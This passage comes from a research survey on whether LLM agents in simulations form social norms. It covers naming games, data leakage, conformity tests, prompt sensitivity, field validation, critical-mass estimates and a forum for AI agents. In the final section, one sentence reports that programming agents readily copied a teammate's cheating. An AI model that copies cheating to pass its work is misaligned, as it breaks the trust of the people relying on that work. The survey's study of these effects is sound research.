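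They also object that after a match, the simulation's code cuts an agent's list of names to the one that worked. This makes later matches on that name more likely, so they consider it trivial that agents choose it again.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, the original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), say that shortening the list is a standard part of the naming game and can't explain agreement across a whole group, because different pairs first match on different names.

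The researchers argue that even if a model recognises the game from its training data, this doesn't help it choose a letter, since all the letters are equally good. The models also misunderstood the situation. The researchers asked eight models, five times each, whether they faced one player or a population, and the models wrongly answered "one player" every time. Some models recommended rigidly sticking to the first successful letter, which would make it harder for the group to agree.

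The reply also cites results that a memorised ending wouldn't produce. Committed minorities overturned conventions that should have lasted if the models were repeating what they had memorised. Groups running on Llama 3.1 switched from one letter to another without any dissenters. The favoured letter differed between models, and individual agents did not always prefer it.

These arguments are convincing against the idea that agents reproduce a published outcome. They are weaker against the idea that the models have learned a rule for playing the game. In Centola and colleagues' mathematical model, copying recent partners is enough for a group to keep a convention and to give it up under pressure from a large enough minority. A language model could have picked up such a rule from its training text, whether or not it recognised the experiment. The group's agreement would still come from interaction,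 but it would be weak evidence about why people agree.

Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that leakage may spoil other experiments, such as those using the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In informal tests in early 2024, most models' outputs cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices in this game.

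### Does recognising an experiment change behaviour?

Models can recognise most of the experiments that researchers run on them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review of 576 simulation studies, gave six recent models the agents' instructions and asked them to infer what each study was about. They were right in 65 per cent of cases. The rate was 95 per cent for bargaining games, 91 per cent for public goods and shared-resource games, and 63 per cent for coordination games. Older models scored 51 per cent in a pilot, which the review takes as a sign that the problem is growing. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the difference may come from the choice of studies.

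A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not use that information while playing. Bin Tareaf asked the models in SILICA whether they recognised each game, and their answers did not predict how they behaved.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran a more direct test by varying whether the prompt named the experiment, which was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In Asch's experiment, people match the lengths of lines after several confederates have given the same wrong answer, and about a third of people go along with the group. In Bose's version, five scripted characters answered wrongly before the model replied. Another version kept the structure but replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols. The table shows how often each model gave the group's wrong answer.

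| Model | Lines, experiment not named | Lines, experiment named | Invented symbols, experiment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |

No model conformed on Asch's textbook task when the experiment was not named, even though the task is one of the most famous in psychology. When it was named, gpt-oss-120B did conform, sometimes stating the correct answer and then giving the group's answer instead. Bose warns that the label may have worked as an instruction, since it contained the word "conformity". The result therefore shows that a label can produce conformity, but not that the model was recalling Asch's data.

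The invented symbols provide better evidence of recall. When Bose named the experiment and also described the agent as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 conformed 46 per cent of the time with lines but only 4 per cent with symbols. It seems to have learned something about the original experiment that didn't carry over to the symbols. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 97 and 86 per cent, which suggests a more general tendency to conform.

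Researchers could do the same in the café by replacing the smoking ban with a rule no real café has, such as a ban on stirring drinks clockwise. If the new rule spread just as well, the agents' knowledge of real smoking bans could not be the main reason for the original result.

### Changing what pays

Another way to separate memory from calculation is to change the payoffs so that the familiar human behaviour no longer earns the most. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game. In the usual version, the players divide 100 points, and people often refuse offers below about a third even though they lose points by refusing. In the altered version, the responder receives 40 points for refusing. An agent that maximises its points should now refuse any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it.

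An agent would refuse very low offers whether or not it had memorised the human result, so only offers between about 30 and 40 points can show whether it had. At first, the same model made and answered the offers, and seven of nine models never made one in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points, and compared the offer at which each responder stopped refusing under the old and new payoffs.

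| What happened to the acceptance threshold when refusing paid 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| It moved to where the new payoff required | 1 |
| It moved in the right direction, but not to the required point | 2 |
| It moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| It didn't move | 3 |
| It appeared only under the new payoffs, at the human level | 1 |
| The model had no clear threshold under the new payoffs | 3 |

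The successful model was R1-Distill, the only one of the 12 trained in step-by-step reasoning. It refused more than 95 per cent of offers of 10 to 37 points and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models in the second row, may have done better than its place there suggests, because its threshold moved from 33 to 40, and an offer of exactly 40 pays the same whether the agent accepts or refuses.

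Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of a memorised result. It refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, although refusing those two would have earned it more. But memorisation explains few of the other failures. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40, so it matched neither the human result nor the most profitable choice. A researcher who looked only at the average refusal rate could not tell these patterns apart.

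Memory of its training data also seems to have affected how Qwen3-32B played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which people often defect in the last round. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more, but the model still defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, after never defecting in the first nine.

In the naming game, Bin Tareaf rewarded agents for choosing different names, and reports that convention formation was "not reversed". Under SILICA's grading scale, this counts in the finding's favour. If "not reversed" means that groups kept agreeing even when they lost points for it, their agreement looks more like a habit than a response to the game.

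### Giving each agent its own list

In SILICA, the five models with detailed records agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the agents were retrieving a convention from their training without negotiating, but SILICA's most useful test overturned that conclusion.

But every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order. The software also entered the first name whenever it couldn't read an agent's reply. Agents might have agreed simply because they all tended to choose the first name. Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own random order and made the software choose a random name for unreadable replies.

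| Model | Interactions with the same list | Interactions with shuffled lists |
|---|---|---|
| The five models with detailed records | 50 | 75 to 129 |
| Gemma 2 | 130 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Not listed here | 14 to 24 times as many, with agreement in two of three runs |

Seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run, so the shared list sped up agreement but was not essential to it. The slowdown for the first five models is larger than it looks, because a group that agrees immediately still scores 50. Their agents went from agreeing immediately to needing roughly 25 to 80 interactions, or about two to seven turns each.

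These five models and Gemma 2 also settled on the same name as before, which shows that they were biased towards the name itself. But R1-Distill's groups moved from A to E when the order changed. The results therefore support a combined explanation, in which a shared bias makes one name more likely at first and the agents then adjust to one another.

Ashery and colleagues shuffled the letters from the start, so this flaw doesn't affect their study. The flaw still shows how easily researchers can reach the wrong explanation from a simulation. Bin Tareaf had planned a large set of checks, but noticed the problem only when reading the transcripts.

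### Changes that leave the rules alone

The order of a list is one of many details a researcher might consider unimportant. SILICA tests changes of form, which present the same information differently, for instance by putting an agent's description in a table. It also tests changes of content, which give the agents different information or instructions, for instance by describing them as selfish.

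Changes to a prompt's form significantly shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons (11 per cent), and changes to its content did so in 56 of 111 (50 per cent). This is partly reassuring, because agents should respond more to a prompt's content than to its layout. But most altered versions had only ten runs, so some real effects probably went undetected.

Some changes of form had very large effects. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points, from 85 per cent to about 27, and Llama 3.1's by 40 points. Putting the description in a table cut the share of Phi-3 groups that formed conventions from 90 per cent to zero.

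Some changes to a prompt's content that a researcher might think harmless have large effects. An instruction to reason step by step reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents never formed a convention in the standard version, but always did when the prompt described the agents as self-interested. A failure to find a norm can therefore depend on the prompt, just as finding one can.

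Larger commercial models have the same problem. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Both agents had a description telling them to be strategic and maximise their payoff, written as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the same team's update of the results, reports that cooperation with GPT-5.2 was 98.2 per cent with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the bullet list.

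The researchers also varied how they described the game, for example in terms of morality or risk, and how they presented earlier rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
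| Format of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Presentation of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

A researcher who ran this check only on DeepSeek would conclude that the format hardly mattered, so the effect of wording needs to be tested on several models.

Interaction can also magnify the effect. Ye and colleagues compared games between two copies of a model with games against four programmed opponents, such as one that always cooperates. They subtracted the average shift against programmed opponents from the shift between two copies:

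*A* = *S*(two agents) − *S*(programmed opponents)

For GPT-5.2, switching from the paragraph to the bullet list shifted cooperation by 27.1 points against programmed opponents and by 75.2 points between two copies. The difference between these shifts, *A*, is therefore 48.1 points. *A* was 46.2 for Claude and 28.7 for Gemini, but −8.8 for DeepSeek. When two agents play each other, one agent's defection becomes part of the other's history and can provoke more defection. Testing agents one at a time can therefore seriously underestimate how much the wording affects a group.

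Ye and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. A simulation that suggests an idea for further study needs only modest checks, such as repeating it with another prompt and another model. A claim about why a norm emerges needs tests of the design choices that could explain the result instead, and advice on policy needs the most extensive checks. This is a sensible answer to the objection that testing everything is impractical. For the café simulation, the obvious first test would be to rewrite the customers' descriptions as bullet lists, since the descriptions determine who smokes, who objects and who gives in.

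A single round of these checks doesn't settle which details matter, because the results can change from one study to the next. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network in which agents mostly interacted with others who shared their views. With GPT-5.2, their earlier paper found that this tendency depended on how many posts the agents saw, but not significantly on how likely the agents were to be active. The later paper found the opposite.

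### Applying three tests to the naming game

Even if a result holds when the set-up is reworded, it may not be a norm. The table lists Anagnou and Salge's three tests. They conclude that the convention in Ashery and colleagues' naming game passes all three. (An agent's *stakes* are anything it acts as if it cares about.) The table also shows how the tests apply to SILICA's original version, for the five models with detailed records, and to the very large populations that Flint and colleagues simulated.

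| Test | Groups of 24, shuffled letters | SILICA, same list for everyone | Very large populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does behaviour become uniform? | Yes | It is uniform from the start | Yes, when they agree |
| Does it depend on agents affecting one another's stakes? | Probably | Apparently not | Probably |
| Do different runs settle on different names? | Yes, but some names win far more often | No sign of it | No |

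The answers to the second question are tentative because they are inferred from the game's design, not tested by experiment. Agents can affect one another's scores by matching or failing to match, so they have a way to maintain a convention. To test whether the convention depends on this, a researcher could give every agent the same score whatever it chose and see whether the group still agreed. In SILICA's original version, agents matched before they could have influenced one another, so a shared preference or the shared list explains their agreement better than social pressure does.

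The third test depends on group size, because above a critical size, every population that agrees settles on the same word. That size ranges from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. Anagnou and Salge call the result *social scaffolding*, meaning that agents influence one another but the structure of the interaction leads every group to the same outcome. The same game can therefore produce a norm in a small group but not in a large one.

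The number of runs also matters for this test. If two names are equally likely to win, five runs will all produce the same name about 6 per cent of the time, and ten runs will do so about 0.2 per cent of the time. Detecting a rarer name takes more runs, because a name that wins one run in ten would be missing from a set of ten runs about 35 per cent of the time.

Passing all three tests doesn't show where the agents' incentive to follow a norm came from. In the naming game, the prompt tells agents to maximise their points, which they earn by matching. The experiment therefore shows that agents can sustain a convention when they are rewarded for it, but not which norms they would form without the points.

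Anagnou and Salge also consider a conformity experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which is similar to Bose's. The other participants are lines of text that can't react to the model, so nobody in the experiment is maintaining the conformity. Anagnou and Salge call this an *emulated regularity*, in which a model reproduces behaviour that people once maintained among themselves. This effect of training is broader than data leakage, because the model doesn't need to have read about any particular experiment.

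### Measuring how much agents influence one another

Members of a group can agree because they influenced one another or because they all started with the same answer. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a way to tell these apart, using opinions on a scale from 0 to 100.

Yang first measures how far one agent moves towards another. The researcher keeps the agent's own opinion fixed, varies the neighbour's stated opinion *v*, and records the agent's updated opinion *u*. The *coupling gain*, γ, is the slope of the line that best fits the results:

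*u* ≈ *a* + γ*v*

where *a* is a constant. An agent with a γ of 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with a γ of 1 follows every change in full. Across five frontier models, γ ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the neighbour's opinion rises by 20 points, Claude's answer rises by 3 and DeepSeek's by almost 9.

The measure is stable when the prompt is reworded, but the effect it measures may not be specifically social. DeepSeek and Claude changed their answers about as much in response to an unattributed number in the prompt as to a neighbour's opinion, so they may have been treating the opinion as evidence.

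Yang's test for a whole group compares its average opinion at the end, *m*₁, with its average at the start, *m*₀:

*m*₁ = (1 − κ)*m*₀ + κ*p*

Here *p* is the answer the model would give on its own, and κ measures how strongly the group is drawn to it. The researcher starts groups at different averages and plots each group's final average against its starting average. A slope near 1 means the group has averaged its members' views (κ near 0), while a slope near 0 means it has ended up at the model's own answer wherever it began (κ near 1).

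Influence between agents can strengthen this pull. If η is the pull towards the model's own answer in each round, then κ = η / (1 − γ). When η is 0.2, κ rises from 0.24 to 0.35 as γ rises from 0.15 to 0.43.

On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, groups mostly averaged their members' views with all four models tested, and group averages moved by no more than 1.5 points. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the average in Claude and GPT-5.5 groups fell by 46 points, almost to zero, while the average in Gemini groups barely moved.

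Opinions can't fall below zero, so Yang also used facts with answers in the middle of the scale. Asked how much of the Earth's surface is water, Qwen groups ended near the correct figure of 71 per cent whether their average began at 15 or 90 (a slope of 0.00). DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting average (a slope of 1.01). Human groups might well correct such errors too, but a researcher who saw only the Qwen agents' agreement could mistake shared knowledge for social influence.

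A model's γ does not predict whether its groups will agree. When Yang had groups of six agents argue in ordinary sentences, the models with the lowest γ came closest to agreement. Yang could predict this only by measuring how far an agent moved when it read a whole group's written arguments.

| Model | Coupling gain, one neighbour | Pull of a group's written arguments | Spread of opinions at the end |
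|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |

Across 16 models, the second measure had a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread, so a stronger pull usually went with closer agreement. The groups were small and Yang ran each only a few times, but it is plausible that researchers need to measure influence in the kind of interaction they are simulating.

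Yang's comparison of different starting points also helps with the dispute over data leakage. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' groups without dissenters, Claude agents kept whichever letter they started with, but Llama 3.1 agents ended on M whether they started with Q or M. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite Llama's switch from Q to M as evidence against data leakage, and it does count against the idea that the agents had memorised the outcome. But it also means that the model's preference, which comes from its training, outweighed the group's history.

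## Do simulations match records of human behaviour outside the laboratory?

Nobody knows yet whether generative agents can reproduce a real change in a norm. Researchers have compared agents with records from two social networks and found a partial match. But no published study seems to have started a simulation before a dated change, such as a smoking ban, and checked whether the agents then changed as people did. Estimates of critical mass from outside the laboratory don't provide a target either, because the most frequently quoted figures measure something else.

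### What field records add

People in a naming game risk a few cents, in a group that breaks up when the game ends, whereas a café owner who ignores a smoking ban can lose customers or pay a fine. Field records can also cover long periods and groups that have a history and were not put together by a researcher. For example, in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018) traced 2,541 changes in English and Spanish usage through books published between 1800 and 2008.

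Field records are harder to interpret than experiments because several causes act at once. For example, the Spanish past subjunctive, a verb form, has two interchangeable endings. Writers chose one of them, *-ra*, about 20 per cent of the time at the start of the nineteenth century and about 80 per cent two centuries later. According to *Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes approximation for inference under a Wright–Fisher model*, which reanalyses the change, it still has no agreed explanation. If a simulation reproduced the change, nobody could tell whether it did so through the same causes.

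Data leakage is also likely when the change is well known. For example, a model playing a smoker in 2005 has been trained on years of later articles about how smoking bans turned out. Recent records reduce this problem, but social networks now limit researchers' access to their data, and privacy concerns can prevent researchers from sharing the data they have.

### Imitating users of X

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested how well a language model could imitate real people on X. They collected English and German messages about politics from the first half of 2023 and kept only those from the most active users. They had the model write either a politician's post on a given topic or an ordinary user's reply to a given post. A separate program predicted whether a user would reply at all.

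For the writing tasks, the researchers used Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from 2024. They first gave it only a prompt with information about the user, and then *fine-tuned* it, meaning they trained it further on real posts and replies.

They scored realism by comparing each generated message with what the person had written. One score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words and short phrases the two messages share. Another converts both messages into numbers that represent their meaning and measures the distance between them, so a lower score means a closer match. They also compared length, topic and tone.

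| Task | BLEU, prompt only | BLEU, fine-tuned | Distance, prompt only | Distance, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 | 0.085 | 2.02 | 1.46 |
| English replies | 0.019 | 0.239 | 2.01 | 1.43 |
| German posts | 0.009 | 0.025 | 2.53 | 1.50 |
| German replies | 0.005 | 0.021 | 3.86 | 2.89 |

Fine-tuning improved both scores on every task, and helped most with English replies. It also made their tone more accurate, raising the correlation between the sentiment of real and generated replies from 0.39 to 0.59. A low BLEU score doesn't prove that a message is unrealistic, since people can make the same point in different words, but the other measures mostly favoured fine-tuning too. These results are a problem for the many simulations that rely on prompts alone.

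The program that predicted whether a user would reply was right 98 per cent of the time in English and 71 per cent in German, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the researchers assumed that a user who hadn't replied to a post had decided to ignore it. Many of those users may never have seen the post, so the program may partly have learned which politicians each person follows.

Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should use a simulation only in the setting where they fitted and checked it. Their evidence is indirect, because they fitted the models separately in each language and didn't test a fitted model in a new setting. But the gap between the languages shows that a method can work well in one setting and poorly in another. This gap may come largely from the amount of data. The researchers had collected almost 100 times as many English replies as German ones but only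 six times as many English posts, and after fine-tuning, the German posts were nearly as close in meaning to the originals as the English posts were.

The study didn't measure norms. Each test covered a single message, so an agent could write exactly like a particular user in the tests and still keep swearing after everyone else had objected.

### Simulating a whole forum

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing a community's behaviour in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. They simulated a technology forum on Voat, a former site similar to Reddit, for 30 days at a time, and compared 30 runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum's records.

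The simulation and the forum had similar numbers of users, new threads and daily visitors, with overlapping 99 per cent intervals. Overlap is weaker evidence of similarity than an equivalence test would provide. The researchers had set the population's growth and the agents' posting rates using ten other periods on the same forum, so some of the agreement came from those settings. The simulated threads were longer than the real ones, and the same two agents met again less often than real users did. The agents had no memory of their own, which may be why.

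The forum's level of hostility is the closest thing to a norm in the study. Simulated posts that opened a thread were much more toxic than real ones, while simulated comments were less toxic. Average toxicity understates this mismatch in where hostility appeared, because the two errors partly cancel out. The amount of hostility also depended on the researchers' choices. They used a model without the usual restrictions, because standard models tend to be polite and agreeable, and they included a tendency towards toxicity in each agent's description.

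*ABSClaw* (He, Gao et al., 2026) describes software that builds simulations from survey, map and network data. It reports that each kind of data brought the results closer to observed outcomes in three real-world cases. Real data therefore seem to help, though a simulation can improve and still be far from accurate. Some of the paper's 193 test tasks concern culture and norms, but the main scores measure the quality of the simulation program, partly using an LLM judge, and not how well its results match records.

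None of these studies shows what agents would do when a norm changes. A researcher could compare agents with records of smoking before and after a ban, mask wearing in an epidemic, tipping after new card machines arrive, posting on a forum after moderators tighten the rules, or fishing after users of a fishery agree on quotas. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind with generative agents.

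Without such evidence, a town council could use agents to think of ways a smoking ban might go wrong, but it shouldn't rely on them to forecast how many people would comply. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) likewise describes suggesting hypotheses as one of the main uses of such simulations.

### Where the field estimates of critical mass come from

Ashery and colleagues report that real-world estimates of critical mass range from 0.3 per cent for changes in language to between 30 and 40 per cent for gender conventions in company leadership. The laboratory figure of 21 to 25 per cent falls within this range. But the studies behind both ends of the range did not measure a threshold.

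The 0.3 per cent is the share of committed writers that Amato and colleagues estimated by fitting a mathematical model to the historical data. In the model, committed writers always use one form of a word. The others copy current usage or follow an institution, such as a dictionary or Spain's language academy.

| Change | Committed share of authors | Form they used |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling reforms by the Spanish academy | 0.6% | Old |
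| British to American spelling in the US | 0.3% | Old |
| *Solo* to *sólo* in Spanish | 2% | New |
| *-se* to *-ra* in Spanish verbs | 0.5% | New |
| British to American words in the US | 0.2% | New |

The 0.3 per cent is therefore the share of authors who kept to British spellings such as "centre", which did not become the norm. Committed authors also need not be campaigning for a spelling. For example, after the Spanish academy replaced *quando* with *cuando*, the old spelling survived mainly in reprints and historical works.

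In the last three rows, the committed authors were on the winning side, but these figures aren't thresholds either. When institutions have almost no influence, the model says that

*o*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *c*) × *o*(*t*)

where *o*(*t*) is the old form's share in year *t* and *c* is the committed share. If *c* is 0.005, the old form loses 0.5 per cent of its remaining share each year and takes about 138 years to halve. A smaller *c* slows the change but never stops it, so the model has no critical mass to estimate. The researchers also included only changes that did happen. To find a threshold, they would have needed failed attempts as well, which Centola and colleagues had in their experiment.

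*Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) cites the language study as evidence that 0.3 per cent of a population can impose its view. Its own example of one committed person changing a convention among 327 people is a mathematical simulation, run on contacts that wearable sensors recorded in a French high school. The committed person succeeded when groups that could agree on a name did so only about a third of the time, which kept both names in circulation, but failed when such groups always agreed.

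The figures of 30 and 40 per cent come from politics, not companies. *From a Small to a Large Minority* (Dahlerup, 1988) cites a common saying that women must hold 30 per cent of seats to make a difference in politics. It examines Nordic parliaments and councils where women held between a quarter and a third of the seats. It concludes that nobody can separate the effect of their numbers from other changes in the same period, and suggests studying "critical acts" instead of a critical mass. The debate goes back to Rosabeth Moss Kanter's 1977 study of a company, but Kanter described gradual change as a minority grows and named no critical mass. *Critical Mass Theory and Women's Political Representation* (Childs and Krook, 2008) finds that later scholars often misread both Kanter and Dahlerup.

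The 40 per cent figure comes from an essay on New Zealand's parliament by Grey (2006), in *Do Women Represent Women?*. Grey suggests that 15 per cent of seats may be enough for women to change what parliament discusses, but that policies favourable to women may take 40 per cent. Women had held only about 30 per cent of the seats since 1996, so Grey could not have measured the effect of 40 per cent there. In debates on child care, pay equity and parental leave, Grey found no single critical mass. Discussion of child care and parental leave increased after women passed 15 per cent, but the party in power mattered too. When women held about 30 per cent, politicians expressed more hostility to feminism, and women members became less likely to say they spoke for women.

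A broader set of records also shows no clear threshold. *Does a critical mass exist?* covers 20 democracies over half a century and finds that women's share of seats grew gradually, without a sudden take-off. But as Grey points out, few of those parliaments were close to 30 per cent women, so the data provide little evidence about what happens above that level.

The best evidence for a typical tipping point is a review by Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*. It reports an average of 24 per cent in models and 27 per cent in empirical studies, with a range from 10 to 43 per cent. But these figures cover only cases in which a minority became a majority. The review also places the tipping point where adoption is accelerating fastest. By then the adopters may include many people whom the original dissenters have won over, so the figures don't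 measure how many committed people are needed to start the change.

Simulations therefore have no single human critical mass to match. The laboratory value is a reasonable reference for agents playing the same game, but it may not apply to smoking or tipping. The field range is too wide to be a useful test. None of the seven estimates in SILICA fell between 21 and 25 per cent, but all fell between 0.3 and 40 per cent, so a researcher who used the field range could call every one of those models human-like. Researchers would learn more by changing the conditions and checking whether the critical mass moves by a similar amount in people and agents. For example, Centola and colleagues' model predicts that a preference for the established name raises the critical mass only slightly.

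### How to test a simulation against a real change

A sound test needs a change with a clear date after the model's training cut-off, such as a new law rather than the slow shift between Spanish verb endings. The agents must also have no access to the web. Even then, the training text may describe similar laws elsewhere, so the researcher should also ask the same model directly for a forecast, to check whether simulating the interaction between agents improves the prediction.

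The simulation should start from the situation before the change. Suppose 20 towns are about to ban smoking on café terraces and 20 similar towns are not. The researcher would use earlier records to set how many people smoke, where they sit and how often others object. The agents should then reproduce a period of ordinary behaviour that the researcher didn't use to set them up. Passing this check isn't enough, because the ban creates a new setting, and Münker and colleagues warn that simulations may become unreliable in new settings.

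Before the ban begins, the researcher publishes the forecast, the number of runs and how close the results must be to count as a match. The forecast should cover every town, including any where the ban might fail, so that nobody can report only the successes later.

The towns without a ban help separate the ban's effect from other causes, such as a rise in tobacco tax. Suppose 20 per cent of smokers in both groups leave the terrace to smoke at first. Six months later, 75 per cent do so in the towns with a ban and 30 per cent in the others. The estimated effect of the ban is (75 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 45 percentage points, provided both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. The simulation also needs to include both groups. The results in the table are invented.

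| | Real towns | Simulated towns |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: weeks until half of smokers leave the terrace | 10 | 1 |
| Level: effect of the ban after six months | 45 points | 48 points |
| Variation: lowest and highest town with a ban | 45% and 95% | 72% and 83% |

The simulation predicts the level to within five points. But it predicts almost immediate obedience and fails to predict the towns where half of smokers ignore the ban. A health minister could use the forecast to estimate the average effect, but not to decide when or where to send inspectors. Differences between places can be large even without a law. *Diffusion of Lexical Change in Social Media* found that people around Detroit used the abbreviation "ikr" ("I know, right?") six times as often as Americans in general.

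The forecast also has to beat simple alternatives, such as assuming that the new ban will work like the last one. The Spanish academy's spelling reforms of 1815 and 1954 took about equally long to spread, so someone could have forecast the pace of the second from the first without a simulation. A single success could still be luck, so researchers would need to repeat the test on several changes, including some that people resisted.

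## What do these simulations show about future societies of AI agents?

Groups of AI agents can do things that no test of a single agent would reveal. But simulations don't yet show which norms agents will form in real use, because deployed groups differ from simulated ones in ways that can reverse a result. The evidence from larger and freer groups is mixed. Agents on a social network barely seemed to influence one another in the network's first twelve days, but programming agents readily copied a teammate's cheating.

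### Is agreement with people the wrong test?

A simulation meant to study AI agents uses real AI agents. Ashery and colleagues write that their letter game "does not treat LLMs as proxies for human participants", so they can treat any difference from human groups as a finding.

If researchers require simulated norms to match human ones, they could also miss norms that have no human counterpart. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulated market in which simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the algorithms settled on different prices, a result that holds whether or not human shopkeepers would do the same.

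The argument is limited because the simulations test real language models in an artificial setting, much as a crash test uses a real car but not a real road. The table compares the letter game with a hypothetical assistant that buys supplies for a company.

| | Letter game | Purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One model for the whole group | Different companies' models, replaced every few months |
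| Tools | None | Email, supplier databases, payments |
| Instructions | Predict a player's next move | "Get a good deal" |
| Incentive | 100 points for a match, −50 for a mismatch | No score, and several aims at once |
| Length | Remembers five games | Months of orders |

Even the letter game's instructions are unusual. The prompt asks the agent to act as an outside observer and predict a player's next choice, and the software then treats that prediction as the agent's own move.

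The difference in incentives probably matters most, since agents in the letter game earn points for agreeing. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent that aims for a good deal but also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. No score determines which aim takes priority, so the outcome depends on the model's training and on how it interprets its instructions.

### When human data matter again

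Human data are still necessary when people and agents share a group. In one experiment that Anagnou and Salge describe, language models chose between product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries written by people and by models. The language models picked the model-written texts more often than human raters did. Without the raters, the researchers could not have told whether the models were biased or the model-written texts were better. If purchasing agents share this preference, human sellers may have to let a model write their listings.

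Results from agents alone may not carry over to groups that include people either. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 879 people and GPT-4o. AI-only networks started out creative but lost variety over time, while networks that included people stayed creative and varied.

Researchers also need human data when they use a theory about people to predict what agents will do. Psychologists distinguish conforming because you think the group knows better from conforming to be accepted. Anagnou and Salge describe a test of this distinction in which six models voted in a simulated meeting on a question with no correct answer. Five conformed more under social pressure, for instance when the ballot carried their names or the vote would count in a performance review. The theory was useful there, but other human findings may not transfer.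 A company that assumed it would take a quarter of its agents to overturn a convention would be relying on a figure from people, but the figures for agents range from 2 to 67 per cent.

### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents to post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents change through contact with one another, using 290,251 posts by 38,830 accounts, and 1.8 million comments, from the forum's first twelve days. The study measured how similar the posts were in meaning.

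| Question | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do posts become more alike? | Posts from different days | The daily average settled quickly, but individual posts stayed varied |
| Do agents move towards the group? | Each agent's earlier and later posts | Small changes, in no common direction |
| Do votes affect what agents write? | Later posts with earlier popular and unpopular ones | No more than chance |
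| Does commenting on a post affect later writing? | The agent's 20 posts before the comment and 20 after | About the same as for a random post from that day |
| Do lasting leaders emerge? | Who commented on whom each day | The most influential accounts kept changing |

The test of votes shows how the method works. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three most popular and the three least popular. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the first three and away from the others:

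net progress = change in distance from unpopular posts − change in distance from popular posts

If the distance from the unpopular posts rises by 0.04 and the distance from the popular ones falls by 0.05, net progress is 0.04 − (−0.05) = 0.09. The actual values clustered around zero, as they did when the researchers randomly shuffled the votes.

The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 of the 45 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. The researchers call the overall pattern "interaction without influence".

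This is good evidence that agents did not change their subjects to suit their audience, but it is weaker evidence about norms, because an agent that writes only about gardening could learn to stop advertising without changing its subject. The vote test also can't distinguish agents that ignored their votes from agents that never saw them.

Li and colleagues conclude that Moltbook differs sharply from human societies, but they didn't apply their measures to people. New members of a human forum might also stick to their own subjects for twelve days. Even if studies of agents don't generally need a human comparison, this conclusion does, because it is about how agents and people differ.

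### Agents or their owners?

Li and colleagues assumed that no people took part in the conversations. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed at the time. Journalists found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

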